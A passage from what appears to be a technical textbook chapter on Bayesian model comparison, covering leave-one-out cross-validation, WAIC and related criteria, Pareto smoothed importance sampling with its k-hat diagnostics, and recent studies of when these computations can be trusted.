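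Exact leave-one-out slightly underestimates predictive accuracy, because each forecast uses $n-1$ observations and the forecaster will use all $n$. Watanabe shows that, for independent observations from one distribution, its average equals the expected score of a model fitted to $n-1$ observations. For the bakery with four weeks of data, leave-one-out averages −6.25, while the true elpd is −6.12. The shortfall is roughly $1/(2n)$ and falls to 0.01 nats after a year.

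Gelman and colleagues describe a correction for this, which Burman proposed in 1989. The correction is lpd minus the average score of the whole data set under the $n$ smaller fits, and it estimates how much the missing observation would have helped. With four weeks of sales, adding it to the leave-one-out score reduces the average error from 0.13 to 0.05 nats and reverses its sign. Few people use the correction because it is usually small.

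K-fold cross-validation applies the same idea with less computation. It divides the data into $K$ subsets, often ten, and refits the model $K$ times, leaving out one subset each time. Each observation gets a log score from the fit that left out its subset, and the scores are summed as before. Leave-one-out is the special case where $K=n$.

Using fewer refits makes the estimate more pessimistic, since each fit has less data. With 50 weeks of sales, the average shortfall in the bakery model is 0.01 nats for leave-one-out, 0.05 for ten-fold and 0.49 for two-fold cross-validation. Vehtari and colleagues say that with ten or more subsets this bias is typically small compared with the variance of the estimate. The division into subsets also adds some randomness. Averaging over several different divisions reduces it but requires more refits.

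In most cases, they recommend shuffling the observations before dividing them into subsets. In a survival study, for example, patients who joined later have shorter follow-ups, so subsets taken in file order would differ systematically. Shuffling is unnecessary if the order carries no information. Balancing the subsets so that each contains a similar mix of groups may also help.

### How accurate the corrections are for the bakery

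With a flat prior, lpd overstates the bakery's elpd by $n/(n+1)$ on average, so this is the correction that a criterion starting from lpd ought to subtract. Gelman and colleagues work out what the variance-based WAIC subtracts on average:

$$\mathrm{E}(p_{\mathrm{WAIC}})=1-\frac{1}{2n}.$$

The following table compares the average corrections. For leave-one-out, the correction is the average difference between lpd and the leave-one-out score.

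| Weeks of sales | Correct value | WAIC, variance-based | WAIC, mean-based | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.307 | undefined |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.707 | 0.929 |
| 52 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.972 | 0.991 |

With one week of sales, leaving out that week leaves no data, and a flat prior alone does not give a forecast. WAIC still gives an answer, and the variance-based version happens to be exactly right on average. With more data, the variance-based WAIC subtracts slightly too much and the mean-based version slightly too little. (The paper's closing formulas for these two errors have the signs reversed.)

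All these errors are small. With four weeks of sales, the variance-based WAIC is 0.08 nats too low on average, while lpd varies by about 1 nat between data sets.

### Watanabe's theorem and singular models

WAIC and leave-one-out get closer together as data accumulate, in the bakery model and in others. Watanabe proved in 2010 that the difference per observation shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^2$, so the total difference over all $n$ observations shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. This holds for each individual data set, up to random variation of the same order, and not only on average. A forecaster with enough data will nearly always rank models the same way with either criterion. In the bakery model, the average difference falls from 0.054 nats with four weeks of sales to 0.0004 with 52.

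The theorem has several conditions:

- The observations must be independent draws from one distribution.
- The parameters must lie in a closed and bounded region, and the prior and the log-likelihood must be smooth functions of them.
- If several parameter values predict equally well and better than all others, they must all imply the same forecast distribution.
- Near the best parameter values, the variation in an observation's log-likelihood must not be too large compared with the loss of expected score.

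The last condition holds if the model is regular or contains the true distribution, but can fail otherwise. The theorem concerns the exact posterior, so a poor simulation of it can make the two criteria differ even when every condition holds.

Independence matters for the comparison between WAIC and leave-one-out more than for leave-one-out itself. Vehtari points out that exchangeability is enough to justify cross-validation.

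The theorem's main advance was to cover singular models, meaning those that are not regular. The theory behind AIC requires the posterior to settle into a normal distribution around one point, but a singular model's posterior need not do so.

A mixture shows how a model becomes singular. Suppose the bakery's model allows for two types of week, with means $a$ and $b$, and gives the first type probability $w$. If all weeks are actually alike, with a mean of 12, the model can reproduce this with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 12 and any value of $w$. It can also do so with $w = 1$, $a = 12$ and any value of $b$, since weeks of the second type then never occur. Likewise, $a$ can take any value if $w = 0$ and $b = 12$. These best parameter values form lines that cross, and the posterior stays spread out along them however many weeks are recorded.

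This makes the posterior mean unreliable, since it may lie far from all of these lines. It affects WAIC much less, because WAIC uses only the log density of each observation under each draw. Draws from distant parts of the lines have very different parameters but imply nearly the same forecast, so the log densities hardly vary between them. As data accumulate, the variance of each observation's log density across draws shrinks, and the sum of these variances approaches a fixed distribution. According to Watanabe, models with hidden variables or a hierarchical structure are generally singular, and so are neural networks, mixtures and hidden Markov models. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) describes his proof as a solid theoretical justification for using WAIC and leave-one-out with such models.

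Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, compares the criteria on a singular model, using simulated data sets of 200 noisy matrices, each with eight rows and eight columns, around a true matrix of rank 2. The model described the true matrix as a product $AB$ of two smaller matrices, which can have many different values and still give the same product. Watanabe fitted a version that allowed rank 2 and a needlessly flexible one that allowed rank 6. The table gives the average shortfall in log score compared with a forecaster who knows the true distribution, in nats per observation:

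| | Model of rank 2 | Model of rank 6 |
|---|---|---|
| True shortfall | 0.071 | 0.117 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.069 | 0.118 |
| WAIC | 0.069 | 0.118 |
| AIC | 0.068 | 0.150 |
| DIC | −5.492 | −1.262 |

DIC's estimates are negative, which would mean that the model predicts better than the true distribution, and that is impossible on average. AIC works for the model of rank 2, which is regular once we count different ways of writing the same product as one. It overestimates the shortfall of the larger model by more than a quarter. This model still has 60 parameters after the same adjustment, and AIC's penalty counts all of them. Watanabe's theory replaces half the number of parameters with a quantity $\lambda$, which measures how much of the prior lies close to the best predictions. For this model $\lambda$ is 24 instead of 30, so the theory predicts a shortfall of $24/200=0.12$, close to the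 simulated value.

An experiment in the 2010 paper gave similar results. Watanabe fitted a neural network with three hidden units to data from a network with one. The true shortfall averaged 0.026, WAIC estimated 0.028, and leave-one-out, computed by reweighting, estimated 0.030. DIC gave −35.1. The correlation between WAIC and leave-one-out across the 100 data sets was 0.996.

In the same experiment, both criteria tended to make the model look better than usual when it had actually learned worse than usual from its data. Across data sets, the correlation between the estimated and true shortfalls was −0.85 for leave-one-out and −0.87 for WAIC. Watanabe proved that this happens generally under the theorem's conditions, because in large samples the two shortfalls add up to a constant, $2\lambda/n$ per observation.

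The bakery example shows why, at least for regular models. If $\bar y$ is far from the true mean $\theta$, the forecast will do badly on new sales. But the past sales lie around $\bar y$, so they score much better under this forecast than under one centred at $\theta$. This advantage grows as $\bar y$ gets further from $\theta$, while the forecast gets worse at predicting new sales.

In the 2022 paper, Watanabe still describes both criteria as good estimators in practice, but proposes computing leave-one-out on one half of the data, scoring the other half with a model fitted to the first, and averaging the two scores. For the rank-6 model, this reduced the typical error in the estimated shortfall from 0.049 to 0.039.

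### Why WAIC can be too optimistic

The theorem describes large samples. To see what can go wrong in smaller ones, Vehtari and colleagues compare series expansions of lpd, WAIC and leave-one-out. All three come from one function:

$$F(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\mathrm{E}_{\mathrm{post}}\big[p(y_i\mid\theta)^{\alpha}\big],$$

where the expectation is an average over the posterior. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives lpd. Leave-one-out is $-F(-1)$. This follows from Bayes' theorem, because one can remove an observation from the posterior by dividing by its likelihood. If the observations are independent given the parameters, the leave-one-out density is then

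$$p(y_i\mid y_{-i})=\frac{1}{\mathrm{E}_{\mathrm{post}}\big[1/p(y_i\mid\theta)\big]}.$$

Expanding $F$ around zero gives a series in the cumulants of the log densities. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. Here the distribution is that of an observation's log density across posterior draws, and $C_1$ is its mean, $C_2$ its variance, $C_3$ a measure of its skewness and $C_4$ a measure of how heavy its tails are, each summed over the observations. The three series are

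$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{lpd}&=C_1+\tfrac12C_2+\tfrac16C_3+\tfrac1{24}C_4+\cdots\\
\mathrm{LOO}&=C_1-\tfrac12C_2+\tfrac16C_3-\tfrac1{24}C_4+\cdots\\
\mathrm{WAIC}&=C_1-\tfrac12C_2+\tfrac16C_3+\tfrac1{24}C_4+\cdots
\end{aligned}$$

with WAIC here on the log score scale. WAIC is lpd minus $C_2$, so its first three terms are those of leave-one-out and all its later terms are those of lpd. When the later terms are small, the two criteria agree, and WAIC differs from leave-one-out by about $C_4/12$. When they are large, WAIC moves towards lpd and becomes too optimistic. The series also explains the preference for the variance-based correction. The mean-based version gives $C_3$ the wrong sign and so departs from leave-one-out one term earlier.

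The later terms become large when an observation's log density varies a great deal between posterior draws. This tends to happen when the prior is weak and few other observations inform the parameters relevant to that observation. Suppose the bakery's model includes the effect of an annual street festival. Sales in one festival week were one unit above the model's estimate of their mean, and the posterior for that mean is normal with variance $v$. If the record contains many festivals and $v$ is 0.1, WAIC and leave-one-out score the week at −1.526 and −1.527. If it contains few and $v$ is 0.8, most of the information about that week's mean comes from the week itself, and the scores are −2.61 for WAIC and −4.22 for leave-one-out. WAIC scores this single week 1.6 nats higher, which could easily change the ranking of two models.

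Vehtari and colleagues suggest checking the variance of the log density for each observation, because WAIC became unreliable in their simulations when any of these variances exceeded 0.4. In the festival example with few festivals, the variance reaches 1.12. They have no theory for this threshold, and exceeding it does not always mean a large error. The bakery's week at 10.5 has a variance of 0.59, yet WAIC was only 0.04 nats away from leave-one-out. Still, when a variance exceeds the threshold, one should compare WAIC with a more careful computation. Adding further terms of the series to WAIC would reduce the bias, but estimates of higher cumulants from a few thousand draws are noisy.

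Gelman and colleagues had offered another explanation for the difference, that the two criteria concern different predictions. On that view, WAIC assesses predictions of new data for groups already in the sample, while leave-one-out assesses predictions for a new group when each group supplies one observation. In the Stan software forum thread *Question regarding a paragraph about high-level LOO vs. WAIC intuition*, a user asked about similar advice in an unpublished manuscript. Vehtari replied that the passage was a mistake. He added that WAIC "fails silently", giving an answer that looks useful but has no clear interpretation.

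Vehtari had promoted WAIC before this research. In a comment on the blog post *practical loo* (2016), he still called WAIC a significant improvement on DIC, but he considered leave-one-out by reweighting more reliable and its failures easier to detect. Many R users compute WAIC with the loo package's *waic* function, and its documentation also states a preference for leave-one-out.

### An election forecast with all four criteria

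Gelman and colleagues apply the criteria to a forecast of US presidential elections. The political scientist Douglas Hibbs had proposed predicting the incumbent party's share of the two-party vote mainly from economic growth. The data cover the 15 elections from 1952 to 2008. For each election, $x$ is a weighted average of the growth in personal income, after inflation, over the preceding four years, and $y$ is the vote share in per cent. The model is a linear regression:

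$$y_i\sim\mathrm{N}(a+bx_i,\sigma^2).$$

The model has three parameters: the intercept $a$, the slope $b$ and the residual standard deviation $\sigma$. The prior is flat for $a$, $b$ and $\log\sigma$. The best-fitting values are $a = 45.9$, $b = 3.2$ and $\sigma = 3.6$, so income growth of 2% implies a forecast of about 52.3% for the incumbent party, with a typical error of 3.6 points.

At these values the log-likelihood of the 15 results is −40.3. AIC subtracts 3 and gets −43.3, which is 86.6 on the deviance scale.

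The other criteria use 10,000 parameter values drawn from the posterior. The log-likelihood averages −42.0 over these draws, 1.7 below its maximum. The chi-squared approximation behind AIC predicts a gap of 1.5 for three parameters, so it works fairly well even with 15 observations.

DIC uses the log-likelihood at the posterior mean. The means of $a$ and $b$ equal the best-fitting values, but the mean of $\sigma$ is higher, at 4.1, because its posterior has a longer tail towards high values. The log-likelihood at these means is −40.5, which gives an effective number of parameters of $2\times(-40.5+42.0)=3.0$ and a DIC of 87.0. Averaging $\sigma^2$ or $\log\sigma$ instead would also give a $\sigma$ of about 4.1, so the choice of parameterisation hardly matters here.

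WAIC starts from an lpd of −40.9, which is lower than the plug-in scores because the posterior predictive distribution is wider. The correction is 2.7 when calculated by adding up the variances of the 15 log densities, and 2.2 when calculated from means. Exact leave-one-out fits the regression 15 times, each time without one election, and scores the missing result. These scores add up to −43.8.

| Criterion | Fit to past data | Correction | Estimated elpd | Deviance scale |
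|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | −40.3 | 3.0 | −43.3 | 86.6 |
| DIC | −40.5 | 3.0 | −43.5 | 87.0 |
| WAIC, mean-based | −40.9 | 2.2 | −43.1 | 86.2 |
| WAIC, variance-based | −40.9 | 2.7 | −43.6 | 87.2 |
| Leave-one-out | −40.9 | 2.9 | −43.8 | 87.6 |

The estimates of elpd lie within 0.7 nats of one another. The model is regular, its prior is flat, and the posterior is close enough to normal for all the approximations to work reasonably well. The criteria that average over the posterior start from a lower fit but subtract a smaller penalty, so these differences partly cancel, as they did for the bakery. Leave-one-out gives the lowest estimate, which is unsurprising because each forecast is based on only 14 elections.

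Despite this agreement, 15 elections may not be plenty for three parameters. The small-sample correction that Burnham recommended raises AIC from 86.6 to 88.8, outside the range of the other criteria. The corrected figure applies to a plug-in forecast, which is too confident because it treats $\sigma$ as known to be 3.6. The posterior predictive distribution allows for a larger $\sigma$.

A leave-one-out score of −43.8 averages −2.92 per election. For a typical election, the model therefore gave the actual result a density of about 0.054, or roughly a 5% probability for the one-percentage-point range of vote share containing that result. Whether that is good depends on how well a rival model predicts the same elections.

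The authors treat the elections as 15 independent data points, though they note that the elections form a time series. For example, the leave-one-out forecast for 1960 uses a regression fitted to all the other elections up to 2008.

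## Computing leave-one-out from one fitted model

Exact leave-one-out needs a new simulation for every observation. In most models, though, removing one observation barely changes the posterior, so the draws from the original fit are close to what a fit without that observation would produce. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by giving some draws more weight than others.

### Where the weights come from

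Suppose the observations are independent given the parameters. We can then treat $y_i$ as the last observation to arrive, and use Bayes' theorem to add it to a posterior that already includes all the others:

$$p(\theta\mid y)=\frac{p(y_i\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y_{-i})}{p(y_i\mid y_{-i})}.$$

Solving for the leave-one-out posterior gives

$$p(\theta\mid y_{-i})=\frac{p(y_i\mid y_{-i})}{p(y_i\mid\theta)}\,p(\theta\mid y).$$

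Because the numerator of the fraction does not depend on $\theta$, we can turn draws from the full posterior into draws from the leave-one-out posterior by weighting each draw by $1/p(y_i\mid\theta^s)$. Parameter values that made $y_i$ improbable get more weight, because including $y_i$ in the fit had made them rarer.

Integrating both sides over $\theta$ leads back to the formula in the previous section, where the leave-one-out density is one over the posterior average of $1/p(y_i\mid\theta)$. With $S$ draws, the estimate is

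$$p(y_i\mid y_{-i})\approx\left(\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{p(y_i\mid\theta^s)}\right)^{-1}.$$

This estimate is the harmonic mean of the densities. Gelfand, Dey and Chang proposed it in 1992. It uses the same table of log densities as WAIC, so it takes almost no time once the model is fitted.

Suppose three posterior draws give densities of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.02 for one observation. The ordinary average is 0.157, so this observation adds $\log 0.157=-1.85$ to lpd. The weights are 5, 4 and 50, with an average of 19.7, so the leave-one-out score is $-\log 19.7=-2.98$. WAIC subtracts the variance of the three log densities, 1.96, from −1.85 and gets −3.81. Three draws are too few for any of these numbers to be a usable estimate. WAIC is below the leave-one-out score here, but it usually errs in the other direction.

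The example shows how much a harmonic mean depends on its smallest value. The third draw has the lowest density, 0.02, and 85% of the total weight. If its density were 0.01, the lpd term would fall by 0.02 nats and the leave-one-out score by 0.61 nats.

### Why the weights can have infinite variance

The full posterior usually has thinner tails than the leave-one-out posterior, because it uses one more observation. Draws far out in the tails are therefore rare but have very large weights.

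For the bakery we can work out how heavy the tail of the weights is. Let the posterior of the mean $\theta$ have variance $v$, and let sales vary around $\theta$ with a standard deviation of 1. A draw at distance $d$ from the observation has a weight proportional to $e^{d^2/2}$. This exceeds a large value $t$ when $d$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\log t}$, and the probability of such a draw is roughly

$$e^{-(2\log t)/(2v)}=t^{-1/v}.$$

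A distribution with this tail has a finite variance only if $v$ is below 1/2, and a finite mean only if $v$ is below 1. After four weeks of sales, $v$ is 0.25, so the weights have finite variance. In the earlier street festival example, which had few past festivals, $v$ is 0.8, so the variance is infinite.

Silva and Zanella (2022), in *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models*, explain that when the weights have infinite variance, the estimate still converges to the right value as the number of draws $S$ grows. However, its error may no longer shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt S$, and the usual standard error may not apply. The sample variance of the weights does not reveal the problem, because it is always finite. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, simulated a case with two exponential distributions whose means differed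 by a factor of three. The estimates still made large jumps after 100,000 draws.

One remedy is to cap the weights. In 2008, Edward Ionides proposed a cap of $\sqrt S$ times the average weight and proved that it makes the variance finite. But the cap shrinks the largest weights too much, which biases the estimate.

### Pareto smoothing

Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) replaces the largest weights with values from a smooth curve fitted to them. For each observation, it works as follows:

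1. Compute the $S$ raw weights $1/p(y_i\mid\theta^s)$.
2. Select the $M$ largest, where $M$ is the smaller of $S/5$ and $3\sqrt S$. With 4,000 draws, this is about 190. Strongly correlated MCMC draws call for a larger $M$.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these weights. Its density for a weight $r$ above the threshold $u$ is

$$\frac1\sigma\left(1+k\,\frac{r-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k-1},$$

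   where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $k$ the shape of the tail. A weak prior worth ten tail values pulls the estimate of $k$ towards 0.5.
4. Replace the $M$ weights, in order of size, with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution.
5. Cut off any new weight that exceeds the largest raw weight.
6. Use the new weights $w_i^s$ to average the densities, and take the logarithm:

$$\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i})\approx\log\frac{\sum_s w_i^s\,p(y_i\mid\theta^s)}{\sum_s w_i^s}.$$

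The PSIS estimate of elpd is the sum of these scores over the observations. Smoothing introduces some bias, but less than capping does, because it gives the largest weights different values instead of setting them all to the same one.

A high value of the fitted shape, Pareto k-hat, also indicates that the leave-one-out estimate may be unreliable. A generalized Pareto tail falls off as $r^{-1/k}$, so for the bakery model $k$ equals $v$, the variance of the posterior mean relative to that of a week's sales. An estimate of $k$ from a few thousand draws tends to be higher when the observation lies far from the centre of the forecast.

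| Pareto k-hat | Raw weights | PSIS estimate, given enough draws |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Finite variance | Converges at the usual rate |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Infinite variance, finite mean | Converges more slowly, but still usable |
| 0.7 to 1 | Infinite variance, finite mean | Large bias, unreliable |
| 1 or more | No finite mean | Unreliable, and so is its standard error |

The boundaries at 0.5 and 1 come from theory, and the one at 0.7 comes from simulations. For leave-one-out, the exact mean of the weights is $1/p(y_i\mid y_{-i})$, which is finite whenever the model gives the removed observation a positive density. A k-hat above 1 therefore means that the available draws look like a sample from a distribution without a mean.

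"Enough draws" has a definition in the current manual of the R package loo, Vehtari, Gabry and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation and WAIC for Bayesian Models*. An estimate is reliable if

$$\hat k<\min\!\left(1-\frac{1}{\log_{10}S},\;0.7\right).$$

The limit is 0.5 with 100 draws and 0.67 with 1,000. From about 2,200 draws it stays at 0.7, because bias is the main problem above that value. The package counts all draws equally, so the limit can be too high when the draws are strongly correlated. Older guides use fixed limits of 0.5 and 0.7.

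A high k-hat shows that an observation is influential, but not why. The manual suggests looking at the effective number of parameters as well, which is lpd minus the leave-one-out score. If this is far below the actual number of parameters, the model probably does not fit the data. If it is below the actual number but the model has many parameters for its data, say more than one for every five observations, the model may be too flexible to predict an observation left out of the fit. This can happen even when the model is true. An effective number above the actual number suggests that the model is badly misspecified.

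WAIC has only a rougher check, which is that the variance of an observation's log density across draws should not exceed 0.4. For the bakery this variance is $vd^2+v^2/2$, where $d$ is now the distance from the observation to the posterior mean, so an unusual observation can exceed the limit even when the posterior is narrow. The week at 10.5 has a variance of 0.59, although the tail shape of its weights is only 0.25.

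Vehtari and colleagues compared the two warnings using the estimated effects of a test preparation programme in eight schools. They multiplied the effects by factors from 0.1 to 4 without changing the standard errors. Higher factors spread the schools further apart, so the estimate for each school depended more on its own result. All methods largely agreed up to a factor of about 1.5. Beyond that, WAIC began to fail when one of the variances passed 0.4, and reweighting began to fail when a k-hat passed 1. PSIS stayed closest to exact leave-one-out. According to the loo manual, WAIC is also likely to fail when k-hat is too high, so forecasters who prefer WAIC still have a reason to compute k-hat.

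### One difficult day at a chemical plant

The stack-loss data are 21 daily records from a plant that oxidised ammonia to nitric acid. The outcome is an inverse measure of the plant's efficiency, and the three predictors are the operating rate, the cooling water temperature and the acid concentration. Mario Peruggia proved in 1997 that, in a linear regression with normal errors, the leave-one-out weights for the last day have infinite variance.

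Vehtari and colleagues fitted this regression 100 times with 4,000 draws each. The k-hat for day 21 indicated an infinite variance but a finite mean, and much of the uncertainty in the total came from this day. With more draws, its score converged to the right value, but slowly, because k-hat was close to 1. Refitting the model once without that day would have been more efficient. In another example, a logistic regression for the survival of leukaemia patients, k-hat stayed above 1 for one patient however long the simulation ran, and that patient's score did not converge.

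They then replaced the normal errors in the stack-loss regression with Student-t errors, which have heavier tails. This reduced both k-hat and the error of the estimate for day 21, because heavier tails make the weights less unequal. Under normal errors, a draw that puts the observation four standard deviations from its prediction has about 3,000 times the weight of a draw that predicts it exactly. Under Student-t errors with four degrees of freedom and the same scale, the ratio is 56. An outlier also moves the fit less under Student-t errors, so the full and leave-one-out posteriors are more alike.

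Student-t errors change the forecast as well as the computation, so they should be chosen because they describe the data better. A high k-hat is often a hint that they may fit better.

### Repairs that keep the model

The most direct fix is to refit the model once for each flagged observation, leaving that observation out, and use PSIS for the rest. If a fit takes ten minutes and three observations have a high k-hat, this adds half an hour. When more than K observations are flagged, Vehtari and colleagues recommend checking the results with K-fold cross-validation instead.

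Moment matching can avoid refitting by moving the draws. In *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling*, Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2019) first use the weights to estimate the mean of the leave-one-out posterior, then shift all draws to have this mean. If k-hat is still too high, they also match the variances, and then the covariances. After each step they compute new weights, which requires evaluating the posterior density at the moved draws.

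In the four-week bakery example, leaving out the week at 10.5 moves the posterior mean from 12 to 12.5 and raises the variance from 1/4 to 1/3. Shifting every draw by 0.5 and stretching the distances from the mean by 15% would produce the leave-one-out posterior exactly. In other models the two posteriors can also differ in shape, and when they do, the moved draws still need weights. The method can handle complicated posteriors because it keeps the existing draws instead of replacing them with a normal approximation. One of the paper's examples has 3,075 parameters and a posterior with many peaks.

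Chang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbative adaptive importance sampling for Bayesian LOO cross-validation*, add other ways of moving the draws. One moves each draw a small step in the direction that makes the removed observation less probable, which partly undoes the effect of fitting the model to it. No single method worked best in their tests, but a combination nearly eliminated the need to refit. They counted a method as successful if it brought k-hat below the threshold, which does not guarantee an accurate score.

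Mixture importance sampling changes the distribution that the draws come from. Silva and Zanella run one additional simulation from

$$q(\theta)\propto p(\theta\mid y)\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p(y_j\mid\theta)},$$

which is a mixture of all $n$ leave-one-out posteriors. For observation $i$, each draw gets the weight

$$\frac{1/p(y_i\mid\theta^s)}{\sum_j 1/p(y_j\mid\theta^s)}.$$

This is one term of a sum divided by the whole sum, so it cannot exceed 1. The score is again the logarithm of the weighted average density. Silva and Zanella prove that the estimate has a finite asymptotic variance under very weak conditions. The method takes about as much computation as one more fit, however many observations there are.

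In this mixture, the share of each leave-one-out posterior is proportional to $1/p(y_i\mid y_{-i})$, so the posteriors that leave out hard-to-predict observations get more of the draws. For the bakery's four weeks, the posterior without the week at 10.5 has a share of 56% and the other three have 15% each. This weighting is usually helpful, but if one observation is extreme, the posterior without it can take up nearly all of the mixture. If the leave-one-out posteriors are far apart, the mixture has several peaks, and MCMC may not move between them.

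Very large data sets pose a different problem, since even computing PSIS for every observation may take too long. Magnusson, Andersen and colleagues (2020), in *Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Bayesian Model Comparison in Large Data*, compute a cheap approximation $\tilde\pi_i$ for all $n$ observations and an accurate leave-one-out score $\pi_j$ for a random subsample of $m$. They then estimate the total by

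$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\pi_i+\frac nm\sum_{j\in\text{subsample}}(\pi_j-\tilde\pi_j).$$

The second term corrects for the average error of the quick scores, which can come from WAIC, from a plug-in prediction or from WAIC with a faster approximation of the variance. The estimate is unbiased with respect to the choice of subsample, and its precision depends on how much the errors vary. With 100,000 observations and a subsample of 1,000, scaling up the subsample alone would give a standard error of about 2,200 nats if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 nats. If the errors in the quick scores have a standard deviation of 0.001 nats, the corrected total has a standard error of about 3 nats. The same subsample can be used for every model being compared. When the accurate scores come from PSIS, their k-hat values still need to be checked.

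### Testing the methods against a better reference

Studies of these approximations have usually treated refitting as the correct answer. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, tested refitting too. They used 37 combinations of a model and a data set, many of which they chose because they expected some method to fail. They ran each method 100 times on each combination they applied it to, with 4,000 draws and a new random seed each time. In nineteen combinations they left out single observations, and in the others they left out whole groups. In fifteen of the nineteen, they did not integrate any parameters out of the model first. The results below are for these fifteen unless stated otherwise.

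Refitting can give an inaccurate log score because it averages the density of the removed observation over a finite number of draws. Suppose an observation has a density of 0.5 under one draw in 10,000 and of $10^{-9}$ under all others. Its true log score is −9.9. With 4,000 independent draws, two thirds of runs would contain none of the rare draws and would give an estimate of −20.7.

The logarithm of a sample average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true mean, so refitting tends to underestimate the score. PSIS takes minus the logarithm of an average weight, so it tends to overestimate the score. The bias for one observation is about half the squared standard error of its score. If each of 500 observations had a standard error of 0.2 nats, the biases would add up to about 10 nats. Independent random errors of that size would typically add up to about 4.5 nats, because they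 partly cancel.

Vehtari and Bockting combine the estimated bias and random error of the total into one predicted error. Their "trust rule" accepts a run if the predicted error is below 1 nat and, for PSIS, every k-hat is also at most 0.7. The rule concerns computational error, which is separate from the uncertainty due to a finite data set.

For a more accurate reference they use a bridge estimator, which combines the draws from the full posterior with those from the refit. It relies on an identity that holds for any function $h$ for which the averages exist:

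$$p(y_i\mid y_{-i})=\frac{\mathrm{E}_{-i}\big[p(y_i\mid\theta)\,h(\theta)\big]}{\mathrm{E}_{\mathrm{post}}\big[h(\theta)\big]}.$$

The average in the numerator is over the leave-one-out posterior and the one in the denominator over the full posterior. Setting $h=1$ gives refitting, and setting $h=1/p(y_i\mid\theta)$ gives the harmonic mean. The bridge uses

$$h(\theta)=\frac{1}{\omega\,p(y_i\mid\theta)+(1-\omega)\,\lambda},$$

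where $\omega$ is the share of draws from the full posterior, adjusted for correlation between draws, and $\lambda$ is the current estimate of $p(y_i\mid y_{-i})$. One computes the ratio, uses it as the new $\lambda$ and repeats until it stops changing. With equal shares no term in the numerator can exceed 2, so a few extreme draws cannot dominate. Increasing the number of draws from 4,000 to 16,000 changed the reference values for single observations by at most 0.13 nats.

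The bridge works only if the two posteriors overlap. When they are too far apart, Vehtari and Bockting first shift the full-posterior draws to the mean of the refit. One of the two Poisson regressions below needed this shift, and the bridge's standard error for it was too small. The bridge's 95% interval contained the reference value in only 71% of runs.

### How the methods performed

Refitting had a typical error below 1 nat for 12 of the 15 models. Its largest errors were on two Poisson regressions, each with four parameters and 262 observations, one of which models cockroach counts. Both models' forecasts are too narrow for the data, so a few observations lie far out in the tails. The table shows each method's average error for these two models, but the two mixture figures for the cockroach model give only the size of the error, not its sign.

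| Method | Cockroach model | Other Poisson model |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | 17 nats too low | 78 nats too low |
| PSIS | 21 nats too high | 61 nats too high |
| PSIS after moment matching | 1.0 nats too high | 1.3 nats too high |
| Mixture | off by 84 nats | 118 nats too high |
| Balanced mixture | off by 4.2 nats | 106 nats too high |

If refitting were treated as exact, PSIS would appear 38 nats too high for the cockroach model, when it was actually 21 nats too high. Increasing the number of draws from 4,000 to 16,000 helped little, and refitting was still 69 nats too low for the other model. Every refitting run for both models failed the trust rule. When Vehtari and Bockting modelled the cockroach counts with a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than the Poisson, every method came within about 1 nat of the reference.

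PSIS was accurate when every k-hat was at most 0.7. Only two of the 15 models met this condition in nearly every run, because the test cases were hard. When any k-hat exceeded 0.7, the estimates were usually too high, and the predicted bias was mostly 4 to 17 times too small. For six models the predicted error was below 1 nat while the actual error was between 1.1 and 3.4 nats, so only the k-hat check revealed the problem. The check also rejected some good runs. For the negative binomial cockroach model, PSIS had a typical error of 0.33 nats, but only 11% of runs passed.

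All PSIS scores come from the same draws, so their errors are correlated. The loo package combines their standard errors as if the errors were independent. In seven PSIS-based cases where more than 90% of runs passed the trust rule, including some with parameters integrated out, a 95% interval that ignored the correlation contained the reference value 81% of the time. Allowing for the correlation raised this to 94%.

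Moment matching did very well on the two Poisson models but made other estimates worse. For a capture-recapture model, which estimates the size of an animal population from repeated catches, the bias rose from 2.2 to 3.7 nats. Moment matching often lowered k-hat without improving the score, probably because it uses the same draws to choose the transformation and to compute the result. Using separate halves of the draws for these two steps removed this bias but added so much random error that the total error did not fall.

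Vehtari and Bockting therefore keep the original PSIS estimate and use moment matching only as a check. If fewer than 8% of observations have a high k-hat, and moment matching lowers all of those k-hat values to 0.7 or below, they withdraw the warning. The check is imperfect, since 37 of the 47 runs that passed it across two models had errors above 1 nat, though none had errors above 2.6. The loo manual of July 2026, by contrast, presents moment matching as a way to obtain more reliable estimates.

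The mixture method was within 0.5 nats of the reference for ten of the 15 models. One of its failures was a model of sleep data with 144 observations, where a single leave-one-out posterior took up 99.8% of the mixture. To prevent this, Vehtari and Bockting multiply each term $1/p(y_j\mid\theta)$ in the mixture by the PSIS estimate of $p(y_j\mid y_{-j})$, which gives all observations roughly equal shares. In one run on the sleep data, this balanced mixture reduced the error from 4.4 to 0.5 nats. They ran both versions on 36 combinations, including those with whole groups, and balancing reduced the typical error on 27.

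Balancing adds random error when the observations are already about equally hard to predict. For another capture-recapture model, the share of accepted runs fell from 100% to 2%, but returned to 100% with 16,000 draws.

### Which method to use first

Vehtari and Bockting recommend starting with the cheapest method and continuing only if its result fails the trust rule:

1. Fit the model once and compute PSIS. Stop if every k-hat is at most 0.7 and the predicted error is below 1 nat.
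2. If only a few observations have a high k-hat, use moment matching as a check on the PSIS estimate. Skip this step if the software does not offer it.
3. Run the balanced mixture, using the PSIS scores to set the shares. Before using the result, check that the simulation has converged, since its chains can get stuck in different peaks.
4. In a hierarchical model, consider integrating out the group-specific parameters and repeating PSIS or the balanced mixture.
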